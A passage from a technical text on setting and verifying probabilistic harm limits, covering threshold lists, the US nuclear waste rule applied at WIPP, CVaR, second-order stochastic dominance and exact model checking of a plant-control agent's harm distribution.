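When the thresholds are tiers of a single harm, replacing their separate limits with one joint limit on the probability of reaching any of them removes the grading. Every run that reaches 100 has also reached 1, so "reaching any threshold" just means H ≥ 1. A joint limit of 0.01 would allow a disaster in one run in 100, a hundred times as often as the list does.

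Joint limits are more useful for different kinds of harm, such as injuries to workers and poisoning of neighbours. If each has a separate limit of 0.001, the probability that at least one occurs can reach 0.002 if the two never occur in the same run. A joint limit of 0.001 on that probability prevents this, but allows one kind of harm to have a probability of 0.001 by itself. Separate limits of 0.0005 ensure that the joint limit is met however the harms are related, but they reject some systems that would meet it.

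A list should also limit the probability of reaching each threshold, not the probability of landing in each band between thresholds. The benchmark in the running example causes a serious accident (harm of exactly 10) with probability 0.0009 and a disaster (harm of 100) with probability 0.0001. Suppose a regulator made these the limits for the two bands, and an engineer found a way to reduce every disaster to a serious accident. The probability of a serious accident would rise to 0.001, above its limit of 0.0009, and the safer system would fail. This can't happen with limits on reaching thresholds, because making any run less harmful never raises an exceedance probability.

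### The US rule on nuclear waste

US law has included a threshold list since 1985. *Containment requirements* (2006), section 191.13 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers the disposal of spent nuclear fuel and high-level and transuranic waste. It requires the total release of radioactive material over 10,000 years to have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the quantities in a table, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times those quantities.

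The table has a separate limit for each radioactive substance. Assessors divide each release by its limit and add up the results to get a normalised release R. The rule is then

P(R > 1) < 0.1 and P(R > 10) < 0.001,

with a single "run" that lasts 10,000 years. The larger release must be a hundred times as rare, so the two points lie on the line 0.1/R², which has the same slope as the Dutch criterion. With only two thresholds on such a steep line, the gap is wide. A repository that releases 9.9 with a probability just under 0.1 passes, at almost 100 times what the line would allow. An earlier proposal, which survives in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix I to Part 960*, used probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, each ten times lower than in the final rule.

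Because of the long period involved, the rule requires only a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, not proof, based on the evidence before the agency.

### Checking the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The US Department of Energy (DOE) buries transuranic defence waste in salt at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in New Mexico. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether the site complies. According to EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*, the agency first certified the site in 1998, has recertified it four times, and expects the next application by 26 November 2026.

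In WIPP's computer models, every release starts when a future drilling crew accidentally bores into the waste. The borehole can bring solid waste or contaminated brine to the surface. It can also let brine into a rock layer above the repository, through which the brine slowly travels to the edge of the site.

The assessments separate two kinds of uncertainty. Where and when people will drill is a matter of chance, while physical quantities such as the solubility of plutonium are fixed but poorly known. The analysts draw one set of values for the unknown quantities, simulate 10,000 futures with it, and plot the resulting exceedance curve. They do this for three batches of 100 sets, which produces 300 curves.

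The number of curves follows from section 194.34 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which requires that, at releases of 1 and 10, the highest curve exceed the 99th percentile of all possible curves with probability at least 0.95. If the draws are independent, the probability that n curves all miss the top 1% is 0.99^n, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 299. EPA's *CARD34 Results of PA* (2010) gives the number needed as 300. The calculation is approximate for WIPP because its analysts use Latin hypercube sampling, which makes the draws dependent by spreading them evenly over each quantity's range.

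Applicants must display the full range of curves, but individual curves don't have to meet the limits. Section 194.34 instead requires 95% confidence that the mean curve meets them. The mean curve averages the exceedance probabilities at each release level, so it gives the overall probability when uncertainty about the physical quantities is treated as another source of chance. Non-binding guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix C to Part 191* also describes a single curve that incorporates this uncertainty.

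Averaging can hide a serious possibility. Suppose 5% of the sampled values imply a 1 in 100 chance of a release above 10, and the rest imply no chance. The mean is 0.0005, which is within the limit of 0.001, yet there is a 1 in 20 chance that the real repository exceeds that limit tenfold. An agency that doesn't know which values are true has no better single probability to act on than the mean, but a regulator who wants protection against the bad 5% needs a second requirement, such as a limit that more than 95% of the curves must meet.

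The distinction did not affect DOE's result in the latest check of WIPP. DOE had asked to use two new waste panels, mainly to replace capacity lost after a radiological incident in 2014. (Section 191.13 counts only releases after disposal, so it excludes accidents during operation.) In *Response to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Request*, Zeitler, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that the mean curve for the enlarged repository was below both limits. In its review, EPA (2025) reported that no individual curve exceeded them either.

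EPA then ran the model with its own inputs. It raised the drilling rate from 99 to 153 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years and changed the chemistry so that brine could carry more radioactive material. The results give the release on the mean curve at each of the rule's two probabilities.

| | Release exceeded with probability 0.1 (limit 1) | Release exceeded with probability 0.001 (limit 10) |
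|---|---|---|
| DOE's analysis | 0.061 | 0.54 |
| EPA's analysis | 0.259 | 1.97 |

EPA's inputs raised the releases about fourfold, but they were still roughly a quarter of one limit and a fifth of the other. The upper 95% confidence bound for the mean curve was also below both limits, and EPA (2025) approved the panels in a letter of 31 July. The confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for a wrong choice of inputs, so EPA's separate run is the more informative check.

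For both runs, the guidance in Appendix C lets assessors ignore any category of events with less than 1 chance in 10,000 of occurring over the 10,000 years. That is a tenth of the rule's limit for large releases, so ten such categories, each just below the cut-off, could together nearly reach the limit without appearing on any curve.

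## CVaR and second-order dominance constraints

A threshold list limits how often a run's harm reaches the top tier, but not how far the harm goes beyond it. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and second-order dominance constraints limit averages over the tail of the harm distribution, so they take the size of the worst harms into account. Averages also let a system offset some harms against others, which a limit line never allows.

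### From value-at-risk to CVaR

The value-at-risk of H at tail share α, written VaR_α(H), is the smallest severity v that a run exceeds with probability at most α. VaR_α(H) ≤ v holds exactly when P(H > v) ≤ α, so a cap on value-at-risk is a threshold list with a single entry, and it too ignores the size of any harm beyond v. At a tail share of 0.1%, value-at-risk is 1 for the benchmark, 10 for system B and 0 for system C, whose disasters occur in only 0.02% of runs.

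CVaR at tail share α is the average harm over the worst share α of outcomes. Banks and insurers also call it expected shortfall. For system A at α = 0.1%, the worst 1 in 1,000 contains all the disasters, with probability 0.00008, and all the serious accidents, with probability 0.00072. Minor injuries fill the remaining 0.0002. Hence

CVaR = (100 × 0.00008 + 10 × 0.00072 + 1 × 0.0002) / 0.001 = 15.4.

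A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all harms at or above the value-at-risk, which is 1 for System A. System A causes minor injuries with probability 0.0072, but only 0.0002 of that probability belongs to the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes. The shortcut includes every minor injury and gives 2.8, less than a fifth of the correct CVaR. It is reliable only when the probability of a harm exactly equal to the value-at-risk is zero.

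Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, correct for such lumps by counting only as much of the lump as fits into the tail share. With v = VaR_α(H), their definition for rewards becomes, for harm,

CVaR_α(H) = ( E[H; H > v] + (α − P(H > v)) v ) / α,

where E[H; H > v] is the part of the mean that comes from runs with harm above v. Their example is a random reward. Subtracting it from 3 gives a harm that is exactly 1 in half of all runs and uniformly distributed between 2 and 3 in the other half. The worst three-quarters of runs consist of the whole upper half, where the average is 2.5, and half of the runs with harm 1. CVaR is therefore (0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1) / 0.75 = 2. Anyone who counts all the runs with harm 1 but still divides by 0.75 gets 2.33. For system B at a tail share of 0.1%, the same mistake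 gives 18, although B never causes harm above 10.

Capping the exceedance curve at height α and dividing the area under it by α gives CVaR without requiring the quantile. For system A at 0.1%, the area is 0.001 × 1 + 0.0008 × 9 + 0.00008 × 90 = 0.0154, and dividing by 0.001 again gives 15.4.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

CVaR is also the solution of a small minimisation problem:

CVaR_α(H) = min over η of { η + E[(H − η)+] / α }.

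Here (H − η)+ is the amount by which harm exceeds the level η, or zero if it doesn't. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021) define CVaR by this formula in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) attributes the formula to Rockafellar and Uryasev and uses it to turn a relaxed form of dominance between multidimensional outcomes into a single CVaR calculation.

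The proof of the formula starts from the inequality h ≤ η + (h − η)+, which holds for every harm h and every η. CVaR is the average harm over the worst share α of runs, so it is at most η plus the average excess over η in those runs. That average excess is at most E[(H − η)+]/α, because the other runs can only add to the expectation. Every choice of η therefore gives an upper bound on CVaR. The bound is exact when η is the value-at-risk, because then every run in the worst share has harm of at least η and every other run has harm of at most η.

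For system A at 0.1%, the levels η = 0, 1, 10 and 100 give 22.4, 15.4, 17.2 and 100. The minimum is at η = 1, the value-at-risk. A verifier can prove that CVaR is at most 19 without finding the minimum, since η = 10 already gives 17.2. The formula also replaces a statement about quantiles with an ordinary expectation, which verification tools can calculate.

### What one CVaR cap guarantees

A regulator can cap CVaR at the benchmark's own value for some tail share.

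| | CVaR at 1% | CVaR at 0.1% | CVaR at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark Y | 2.8 | 19 | 100 |
| System A | 2.24 | 15.4 | 82 |
| System B | 1.8 | 10 | 10 |
| System C | 2.0 | 20 | 100 |

All three systems pass at 1%, but system C fails at 0.1%. At 1%, every entry is exactly 100 times the mean because no system causes harm in more than 1% of runs, so the worst 1% contains all the harm. Chapman and colleagues prove that CVaR never exceeds the mean divided by α when costs can't be negative, and here it equals that bound. A cap on CVaR therefore adds something to a cap on the mean only if the tail share is smaller than the probability of any harm.

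A single cap c also limits how often severe harm can occur. Take a severity x above c and let q = P(H ≥ x). The exceedance curve is then at least q high all the way from 0 to x. If q were α or more, the curve cut off at height α would cover an area of at least αx, so CVaR would be at least x, which breaks the cap. So q must be below α. The area is then at least qx and CVaR is at least qx/α, which gives

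P(H ≥ x) ≤ αc/x for every x > c.

This is a limit line of slope −1 with base point αc. With the benchmark's values, the cap at 1% implies the line 0.028/x for severities above 2.8, and the cap at 0.1% implies 0.019/x for severities above 19. The probability of a disaster is then at most 0.00019, just below system C's 0.0002. No lower line would be valid, because a system that causes harm x with probability αc/x and no harm otherwise has a CVaR of exactly c.

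The cap guarantees nothing about harm levels below c. A system that causes harm of 19 in every run has a CVaR of 19 at any tail share, so it passes the cap at 0.1%, even though its mean harm is almost 700 times the benchmark's. A regulator who caps CVaR at a small tail share also needs to cap the mean or cap CVaR at several tail shares.

CVaR has an advantage when many systems share one limit. The CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs, however the parts depend on each other, a property called subadditivity. Suppose ten plants run copies of one AI agent and each meets a CVaR cap of 1.9 at 0.1%. Their total harm has a CVaR of at most 19 at the same level, even if one fault makes all ten fail together. With a limit line steeper than −1, each plant's share would have to be much smaller to cover that case.

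Value-at-risk lacks this property. If two independent plants each have a disaster of severity 100 with probability 0.0008, value-at-risk at 0.1% is 0 for each plant but 100 for the pair. CVaR is 80 for each and just over 100 for the pair, which is below the sum of 160. This gap means that shares adding up to the total guarantee that the total limit is met, but are stricter than necessary when plants fail independently.

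### Second-order dominance

A second-order dominance constraint requires

E[(H − η)+] ≤ E[(Y − η)+] for every level η.

The left side is the area under the system's exceedance curve to the right of η. In insurance terms, η is a deductible and (H − η)+ is the claim the insurer pays, so the constraint requires the expected claim to be no higher than the benchmark's for every deductible. Much of the literature states second-order dominance for payoffs. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (Guan, Huang and Wang, 2024) explains that reinterpreting payoffs as losses turns it into the increasing convex order, which actuaries call the stop-loss order.

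| Expected excess over η | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 10 | η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark Y | 0.0280 | 0.0180 | 0.0090 | 0 |
| System A | 0.0224 | 0.0144 | 0.0072 | 0 |
| System B | 0.0180 | 0.0162 | 0 | 0 |
| System C | 0.0200 | 0.0198 | 0.0180 | 0 |

Systems A and B pass, while C fails at η = 1 and η = 10. System B's curve is 0.0008 above the benchmark's between severities 1 and 10, an excess area of 0.0008 × 9 = 0.0072. Between 10 and 100 it is 0.0001 below, a saving of 0.0001 × 90 = 0.0090. This saving offsets the excess because it is larger and lies at higher severities. System C has the opposite pattern, with its excess between 10 and 100, and no area beyond 100 offsets it. Its savings at lower severities don't count at η = 10, because the test there includes only the area to the right of 10.

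Checking the constraint at four levels is enough to prove it for every η. The benchmark's expected excess falls linearly between neighbouring severities. The system's expected excess is convex in η, so if it is no higher than the benchmark's at both ends of an interval, it is no higher anywhere in between. At the top level, 100, the condition forbids any harm greater than the benchmark's worst.

Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, likewise restrict η to the range of the benchmark, but they compare the long-run distribution of rewards or costs per step, not the total of a run. First-order dominance can similarly reduce to a finite system of probability constraints (*Bilevel Optimization under Uncertainty*, 2019). The number of constraints matters even more when an engineer is still choosing the design. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance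 Constraints in Optimization* (2025) solves one example with 3 second-order constraints, where two older methods need 506 and 550.

### Who agrees with a second-order verdict

A first-order verdict holds for every disutility function that never falls as harm rises, whereas second-order dominance needs agreement only among those functions that are also convex, so that each further unit of harm is at least as bad as the one before. On the scale of the running example, any such function with u(0) = 0 has the form

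u(x) = a₀x + a₁(x − 1)+ + a₂(x − 10)+,

with no negative coefficients. The expected disutility is then a weighted sum of the expected excesses over 0, 1 and 10, and if none of these is higher than the benchmark's, the sum isn't either. Haskell and Jain give the same reason for using dominance: without a lot of information about a decision maker, it is hard to choose one utility function to represent them.

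Guan and colleagues describe the constraint in another way. A system meets it exactly when adding some extra amount to the system's harm can produce the benchmark's distribution. The extra amount may be negative in some runs, but for every x it must average at least zero over all runs where the system's harm is x or more. System B, for example, has serious accidents with probability 0.0018. Suppose 0.0001 of this probability becomes disasters, 0.0008 becomes minor injuries, and the remaining 0.0009 is unchanged. The average harm in these runs rises from 10 to 11. Adding minor injuries to harmless runs with probability 0.0082 then produces the benchmark. First-order dominance would not allow serious accidents to be reduced to minor injuries in this way, because the extra amount could never be negative.

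### Why second-order dominance is a CVaR cap at every tail share

If a system meets the second-order constraint, then η + E[(H − η)+]/α is no larger for H than for Y at any η, so its minimum over η is no larger either. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, that minimum is CVaR_α, so CVaR_α(H) ≤ CVaR_α(Y) at every tail share α.

For the converse, suppose all these caps hold, and take a level η that harm exceeds with some positive probability α. (If harm never exceeds η, the expected excess is zero and there is nothing to prove.) The worst share α consists of exactly the runs above η, so CVaR_α(H) equals η + E[(H − η)+]/α. For Y, the same expression is at least CVaR_α(Y). Hence

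E[(H − η)+]/α = CVaR_α(H) − η ≤ CVaR_α(Y) − η ≤ E[(Y − η)+]/α,

and multiplying by α gives the second-order constraint.

Checking CVaR at a few tail shares isn't enough, however. System C passes at 1% and at 0.01%, and fails only for tail shares between 0.01% and 0.2%. Even caps at all three of the benchmark's exceedance probabilities can miss a violation. A system that causes harm of 50 with probability 0.00038 has CVaRs of 1.9 at 1%, 19 at 0.1% and 50 at 0.01%, so it meets all three caps. But its expected excess over 10 is 40 × 0.00038 = 0.0152, against 0.0090 for the benchmark. To verify second-order dominance exactly, one should therefore check expected excess at the benchmark's severities rather than CVaR at its exceedance probabilities.

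### Which form implies which

If a system's exceedance curve is nowhere above the benchmark's, the area under it beyond each η is no larger than the benchmark's. First-order dominance therefore implies second-order dominance, which implies the CVaR cap at each tail share. Neither implication holds in reverse. System B meets the second-order constraint but not the first-order one, and system C meets the cap at 1% but not the second-order constraint. Value-at-risk is consistent with first-order but not second-order dominance, as *Efficient frontiers for portfolios under SSD and law-invariant risk measures* (2022) points out. For example, system B's value-at-risk at 0.1% is 10, against the benchmark's 1.

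Any system that meets the limit line also meets a threshold list, but meeting the list does not guarantee meeting any of the limits on averages. System D exploits the gap between thresholds by causing harm of 99 with probability 0.001. Its mean harm is 0.099, and its CVaR is 9.9 at 1% and 99 at 0.1%.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any harm ≤ 0.01 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
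| Mean harm ≤ 0.028 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Threshold list at 1, 10 and 100 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Limit line (first-order dominance) | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Second-order dominance | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| CVaR at 1% ≤ 2.8 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CVaR at 0.1% ≤ 19 | pass | pass | fail | fail |

### The value judgement behind each form

The forms differ in how much moderate harm they let a system exchange for severe harm. One way to compare them is to find the highest exceedance probability each allows at each severity if the system uses its whole allowance there.

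| | Highest P(H ≥ 1) | Highest P(H ≥ 10) | Highest P(H ≥ 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order dominance | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Second-order dominance | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Mean ≤ 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.0028 | 0.00028 |
| CVaR at 1% ≤ 2.8 | 1 | 0.0028 | 0.00028 |
| CVaR at 0.1% ≤ 19 | 1 | 1 | 0.00019 |

The second-order figures follow from the inequality (x − η) P(H ≥ x) ≤ E[(H − η)+]. For example, the benchmark's expected excess over 1 is 0.018, so the probability of harm of 10 or more is at most 0.018/9 = 0.002.

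First-order dominance permits no trade-off between disasters and serious accidents. Second-order dominance allows a system that causes fewer disasters to have up to twice as many serious accidents, but it never allows more disasters than the benchmark. A cap on the mean permits trade-offs in both directions, with one disaster counting as ten serious accidents. A CVaR cap uses the same ratio but counts only the worst share of runs.

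Second-order dominance therefore suits a regulator who will not accept more disasters but otherwise wants less harm in total. There are two reasons to prefer first-order dominance, which is stricter. People at different distances from a plant may suffer different harms, and under second-order dominance an operator can make the neighbours safer while making the workers less safe. The second-order verdict also depends on the numbers assigned to harms. If a disaster counted as 80 instead of 100, the benchmark's expected excess over 1 would fall from 0.0180 to 0.0160, and system B, with 0.0162, would fail. A first-order verdict stays the same under any renumbering that keeps the harms in order.

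### Harm without a finite mean

CVaR and second-order dominance constraints fail if harm has no finite mean. The limit line 0.01/x with no largest harm corresponds to such a benchmark. Its expected excess over every level η is infinite, so every system would satisfy the second-order constraint, even one that kills everybody. Its CVaR is also infinite at every tail share, so caps taken from it would rule nothing out. The line itself still works as a constraint because the probability at each severity is finite. For the same reason, value-at-risk exists for any distribution, whereas *Efficient frontiers for portfolios under SSD and law-invariant risk measures* defines CVaR only for distributions with a finite mean. Guan and colleagues restrict their theorems in the same way.

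If the benchmark's harm has a finite mean and the system's doesn't, the system correctly fails. Testers could still miss the failure, because the average harm in any finite number of test runs is finite.

If harm has a maximum M, such as the death of everyone on Earth, the mean is finite but depends on where the regulator sets M, as it does for the line 0.01/x. The mean is even more sensitive to M when the curve is flatter. If the slope of −0.53 that Düzgün reports for Japanese landslides continued to ever larger events, the mean would roughly triple with each tenfold increase in M. A safer approach is to count every harm above M as M when calculating averages, and to set a separate limit on the probability of exceeding M.

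### Safe sets of states

A CVaR cap can also determine the conditions under which a system may start to operate. Chapman and colleagues consider a system that should stay within a desired region, such as a range of water levels. A function g measures how far each state lies outside the region, and the severity of a run is the largest value of g that occurs during it. The risk-sensitive safe set for tail share α and limit r contains every initial state x from which some policy achieves

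CVaR_α( max over t of g(X_t) ) ≤ r.

Lowering α or r can only shrink the set. If α = 1 and g is 1 outside the region and 0 inside it, the condition becomes a limit on the probability of leaving the region. The definition therefore extends an older one that ignores how far the system strays from the region.

Severity here is measured by the peak rather than the total. This suits floods, where the highest water level can indicate how far the water spreads, but when seven workers at a plant suffer minor injuries one after another, severity has to be measured by the total.

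These sets are hard to calculate because CVaR is time-inconsistent: a policy that is optimal when viewed from the start may no longer be optimal when viewed from a later time. The usual method of working backwards from the end of the run therefore doesn't apply directly. Chapman and colleagues avoid the problem with an upper bound,

CVaR_α( max g(X_t) ) ≤ (1/γ) log( (1/α) E[ Σ exp(γ g(X_t)) ] ),

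where γ ≥ 1 is a parameter that the analyst chooses. To derive it, they replace the maximum with a smooth function that is never smaller, move the logarithm outside the CVaR, and then bound CVaR by the mean divided by α. What remains is an ordinary expected total cost, so for a given γ the analyst solves one standard MDP and reuses the answer for every tail share. Any state that the bound accepts is truly in the safe set, but the bound also rejects some safe states, and its last step becomes very loose as α approaches zero.

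They tested the method on a model of two stormwater tanks with an automatic valve over two hours. Severity was the height of the water above a tank's limit. They varied r from 0.5 to 1.5 feet and the tail share from 99% down to 0.1%. The bound recovered between 66.0% and 84.4% of the estimated safe set, with the lowest figure at the smallest tail share and the largest r. These percentages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the estimated safe set contains only the states that are safe under the policy the method produced, and a better policy might make more states safe.

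An earlier version of this work, *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019), compared CVaR with exponential disutility, a standard way to penalise large costs. The exponential criterion could produce a policy with a lower mean and variance, but this did not guarantee the lowest average cost over the worst outcomes.

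Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, give a method that follows the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and can in principle calculate the safe sets exactly. They first fix η and find the policy that minimises the expected excess of the peak over η, which is a standard problem once the state includes the highest value of g so far. They then search for the best η. *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (2021) uses the same extended state for runs that never end. The extra variable makes the model larger, and Chapman, Fauß and Smith acknowledge that this limits the size of system they can handle. If severity is the total harm of a run, the state must include the running total instead of the peak.

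## Exact model checking when the system's behaviour is fixed

Once a policy fixes the agent's choices, the world model is a Markov chain, and a verifier can calculate the whole exceedance curve of H from it. The chain's states don't record the harm already done, so the standard remedy, called unfolding, adds the accumulated harm to the state.

### Unfolding the plant model

The plant model from the first section shows how this works. In a four-hour run, "always vent" breaks the limit on minor injuries and "always hold" breaks the limit on disasters. Suppose the agent instead chooses at random whenever the pressure has risen, venting with probability 0.33 and holding with probability 0.67. An hour in the strained state then has three possible outcomes:

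- The agent vents, which causes harm 1 and returns the plant to normal (probability 0.33).
- The agent holds successfully and the plant returns to normal without harm (0.67 × 0.995 = 0.66665).
- The agent holds and a vessel bursts, which causes harm 100 and stops the plant (0.67 × 0.005 = 0.00335).

Each state of the unfolded model pairs a plant state with the harm caused so far, such as "strained, 1" for a plant that is under pressure and has already caused harm 1. The counter stops at the top threshold, here 100, so a burst leads to "stopped, 100+" whether or not the agent vented earlier. If runs can keep adding harm, the model could have infinitely many states without this cap. Three plant states and 101 harm levels make 303 pairs, but only six can occur within four hours.

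The verifier starts with probability 1 on "normal, 0" and calculates the probability of each state hour by hour. After two hours, for example, "normal, 0" has probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.66665 = 0.986767. The first term is the probability that the pressure never rose, and the second is the probability that it rose and the agent held successfully.

| Hour | normal, 0 | strained, 0 | normal, 1 | strained, 1 | normal, 2 | stopped, 100+ |
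|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.986767 | 0.0099 | 0.0033 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000335 |
| 3 | 0.983499 | 0.009868 | 0.006534 | 0.000033 | 0 | 0.0000667 |
| 4 | 0.980242 | 0.009835 | 0.009747 | 0.0000653 | 0.0000109 | 0.0000998 |

Adding up the last row from the right gives the exceedance curve.

| Severity x | P(H ≥ x) | Limit 0.01/x | Largest share used |
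|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009923 | 0.01 | 99.2% |
| 2 | 0.0001107 | 0.005 | 2.2% |
| 3 to 100 | 0.0000998 | falls from 0.0033 to 0.0001 | 99.8% |

The randomising agent therefore meets the threshold list at 1, 10 and 100, though only narrowly at 1 and 100. If a run has no fixed length, the verifier can't stop after a set number of hours, so it solves a system of linear equations with one unknown for each pair.

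### What each form costs to check

Checking a threshold list with K tiers requires K probabilities, which can all be computed from one unfolding up to the highest tier. Checking a limit line requires the exceedance probability at every harm level a run can reach, including levels above the cap. In the plant, an agent that vents once and later bursts a vessel causes harm 101. The line allows an exceedance probability of 0.0000990 at that level, but the capped model gives only an upper bound of 0.0000998, which is too loose to determine whether the agent meets the limit.

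Counting up to 101 settles it, since the probability of reaching 101 is only 0.00000011. If there is no largest harm, an average can take the place of further counting. For every x ≥ N,

x P(H ≥ x) ≤ E[H; H ≥ N],

where the right side is the part of the mean that comes from runs with harm of at least N. If this part is at most 0.01, the system meets the line 0.01/x at every severity from N upwards. For the plant with N = 100 it is 0.00998, so the system meets the entire line.

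CVaR and second-order dominance need the expected excess E[(H − η)+]. With whole-number harm, the area under the curve up to η is a sum, so

E[(H − η)+] = E[H] − [P(H ≥ 1) + P(H ≥ 2) + … + P(H ≥ η)].

The plant's mean harm is 0.019817. Computing it requires no unfolding, because expected harms add up along a run without a counter. Subtracting P(H ≥ 1) from the mean leaves an expected excess over 1 of 0.009894. The value-at-risk at a tail share of 0.1% is 1, so a verifier that counts harm only up to 1 can compute the CVaR as 1 + 0.009894/0.001 = 10.9, well below the benchmark's 19.

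*Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022) describes a method that avoids the subtraction. A counter in the model tracks accumulated cost until it reaches a cut-off. For each state in which a run can cross the cut-off, the verifier multiplies the probability of crossing there by the sum of the overshoot and the expected remaining cost, then adds up these products to get the expected excess. The expected remaining cost can be computed on the original model, so the counter can stop at the cut-off and the result still reflects the full size of the worst harms.

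| Form | What the verifier calculates | Highest level to count |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold list with K tiers | K exceedance probabilities | Top tier |
| Limit line | Exceedance probability at every reachable level | Largest harm, or a level above which an average gives a bound |
| CVaR at tail share α | Mean and curve | Value-at-risk at α |
| Second-order dominance | Mean and curve, summed at each benchmark severity | Benchmark's largest harm |

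The plant passes the second-order test at η = 0, 1 and 10. At η = 10 its expected excess is 0.00899, just under the benchmark's 0.0090. It fails at η = 100 because a harm of 101 occurs about once in nine million runs. It also fails first-order dominance against the same benchmark, even though it meets the line 0.01/x. A regulator who finds this absurd can count every harm above 100 as 100, or choose a benchmark that allows for sums of harms.

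### Solving one harm level at a time

Unfolding multiplies the number of states by the number of harm levels, so a large model may not fit in memory. Hensel and colleagues explain that Storm can instead attach amounts of harm to the model's steps, rather than its states, and solve a series of problems on the original, much smaller model.

To see why this works, let q_k(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will cause at least k more harm. A harmless step leaves k unchanged, and a step with harm c reduces it to k − c. For the plant in the strained state with three hours left,

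q₂(strained) = 0.33 q₁(normal) + 0.66665 q₂(normal) + 0.00335,

where both values on the right are for a plant with two hours left. If the solver has already dealt with level 1, q₁(normal) is a known number, 0.0033335. The only unknowns in the problem for level 2 are the values of q₂, one per state of the original model. The solver then moves on to level 3, and so on. It must keep old results only as far back as the largest harm of a single step. Hensel and colleagues report that the lower memory use makes much larger models feasible and often reduces the running time too.

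Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, demonstrate such queries on a children's board game in which players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The full model has 22,469 states. A short Python loop runs 41 queries, one for each limit on the number of rounds from 0 to 40, and plots the probability of winning within each limit. Unfolding for all 41 values could have produced up to 921,000 states. For harm, the equivalent query is

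`P=? [ F{"harm"}<=9 "end" ]`,

whose answer is 1 − P(H ≥ 10). Repeating the query for each whole number traces out the exceedance curve.

A verifier can also shrink the original model first. Storm can merge states with equivalent behaviour, which shrank the board game's model by 95%. If the query concerns harm, steps from merged states must also cause the same harm.

### Quantile queries

An engineer may want to know what severity at most 1 in 1,000 runs exceed, rather than how often runs exceed a given severity. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, call this a quantile query. It takes a probability and returns the smallest cost bound r such that a run reaches its goal within the bound with at least that probability. If the goal is the end of the run and the required probability is 1 − p, the answer is the value-at-risk of H at tail share p.

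| Tail share p | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile for the plant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 101 |

The jump from 2 to 100 shows how sensitive a quantile can be near a step of the curve.

The last entry is the largest harm that can occur with positive probability. Ummels and Baier give a fast algorithm for queries of this kind, where the required probability is 0 or 1. It is similar to the algorithm for finding shortest routes on a map, and its running time doesn't depend on the size of the costs. A verifier can therefore quickly establish that harm never exceeds some value M, if the model is small enough to write down. For other probabilities in a Markov chain, their method tries increasing cost bounds up to a calculated maximum, and its running time grows with the largest cost.

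### Distributional model checking

*Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking* (Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng, 2023) computes the full distribution in a single calculation and then derives any measure the user wants, such as the variance, value-at-risk or CVaR. Its method for Markov chains works like the hand calculation above. It records the probability of each pair of state and accumulated cost, and moves these probabilities forward one step at a time. It stops when the total probability of undecided runs is at most a chosen accuracy ε. The error in each probability is then at most ε, and so is the total probability that the method cuts off at the high end.

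For an unfinished run, the method counts only the harm caused so far, which is never more than the run's total harm. The calculated exceedance probabilities may therefore be too low by up to ε, and a verifier should add ε to each before comparing it with a limit. The method also assigns infinite harm to any run that never reaches its goal, so the goal must include every way a run can end, such as a plant stopping after a burst.

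Elsayed-Aly and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmark models of communication protocols. The results for the largest version of each are as follows.

| Model | States | Transitions | Range of costs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signing (EGL) | 9.6 million | 9.7 million | up to 50 | 1 second |
| Leader election | 12 million | 13 million | up to 20 | 9 seconds |
| Herman's token ring | 130,000 | 130 million | up to 140 | 39 minutes |

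The number of states is a poor guide to the running time. The token ring has the fewest states but by far the most transitions and the widest range of costs. The range also matters in a robot navigation model with only 23,000 states, where the calculation took about half an hour because delays could reach 600 time units.

The accuracy was also modest compared with what harm limits require. The navigation model ran with ε = 0.001, which equals the whole allowance for serious accidents in the running example. Several other models used ε = 0.00001, a tenth of the allowance for disasters. CVaR magnifies such errors because it divides by the tail share α. If harm can't exceed 100, an error of ε in the curve can change CVaR by up to 100ε/α. With a tail share of 0.1%, the change is at most 1 for ε = 0.00001, which is tolerable against a cap of 19, but up to 100, the entire scale, for ε = 0.001.

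The alternative method in the same tests stores a distribution over a fixed number of cost levels for every state and updates all the distributions until they converge. It took 72 minutes on the contract-signing model and 21 minutes on the largest token ring, where it was faster than the forward method. Its CVaR values on the three models in the table differed from the forward method's by 0.1% to 1.2%. In a separate drone model, it gave a CVaR of 168.8, compared with 169.6 from the forward method, and an error in that direction could let an unsafe system pass.

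### Harm that is not a whole number

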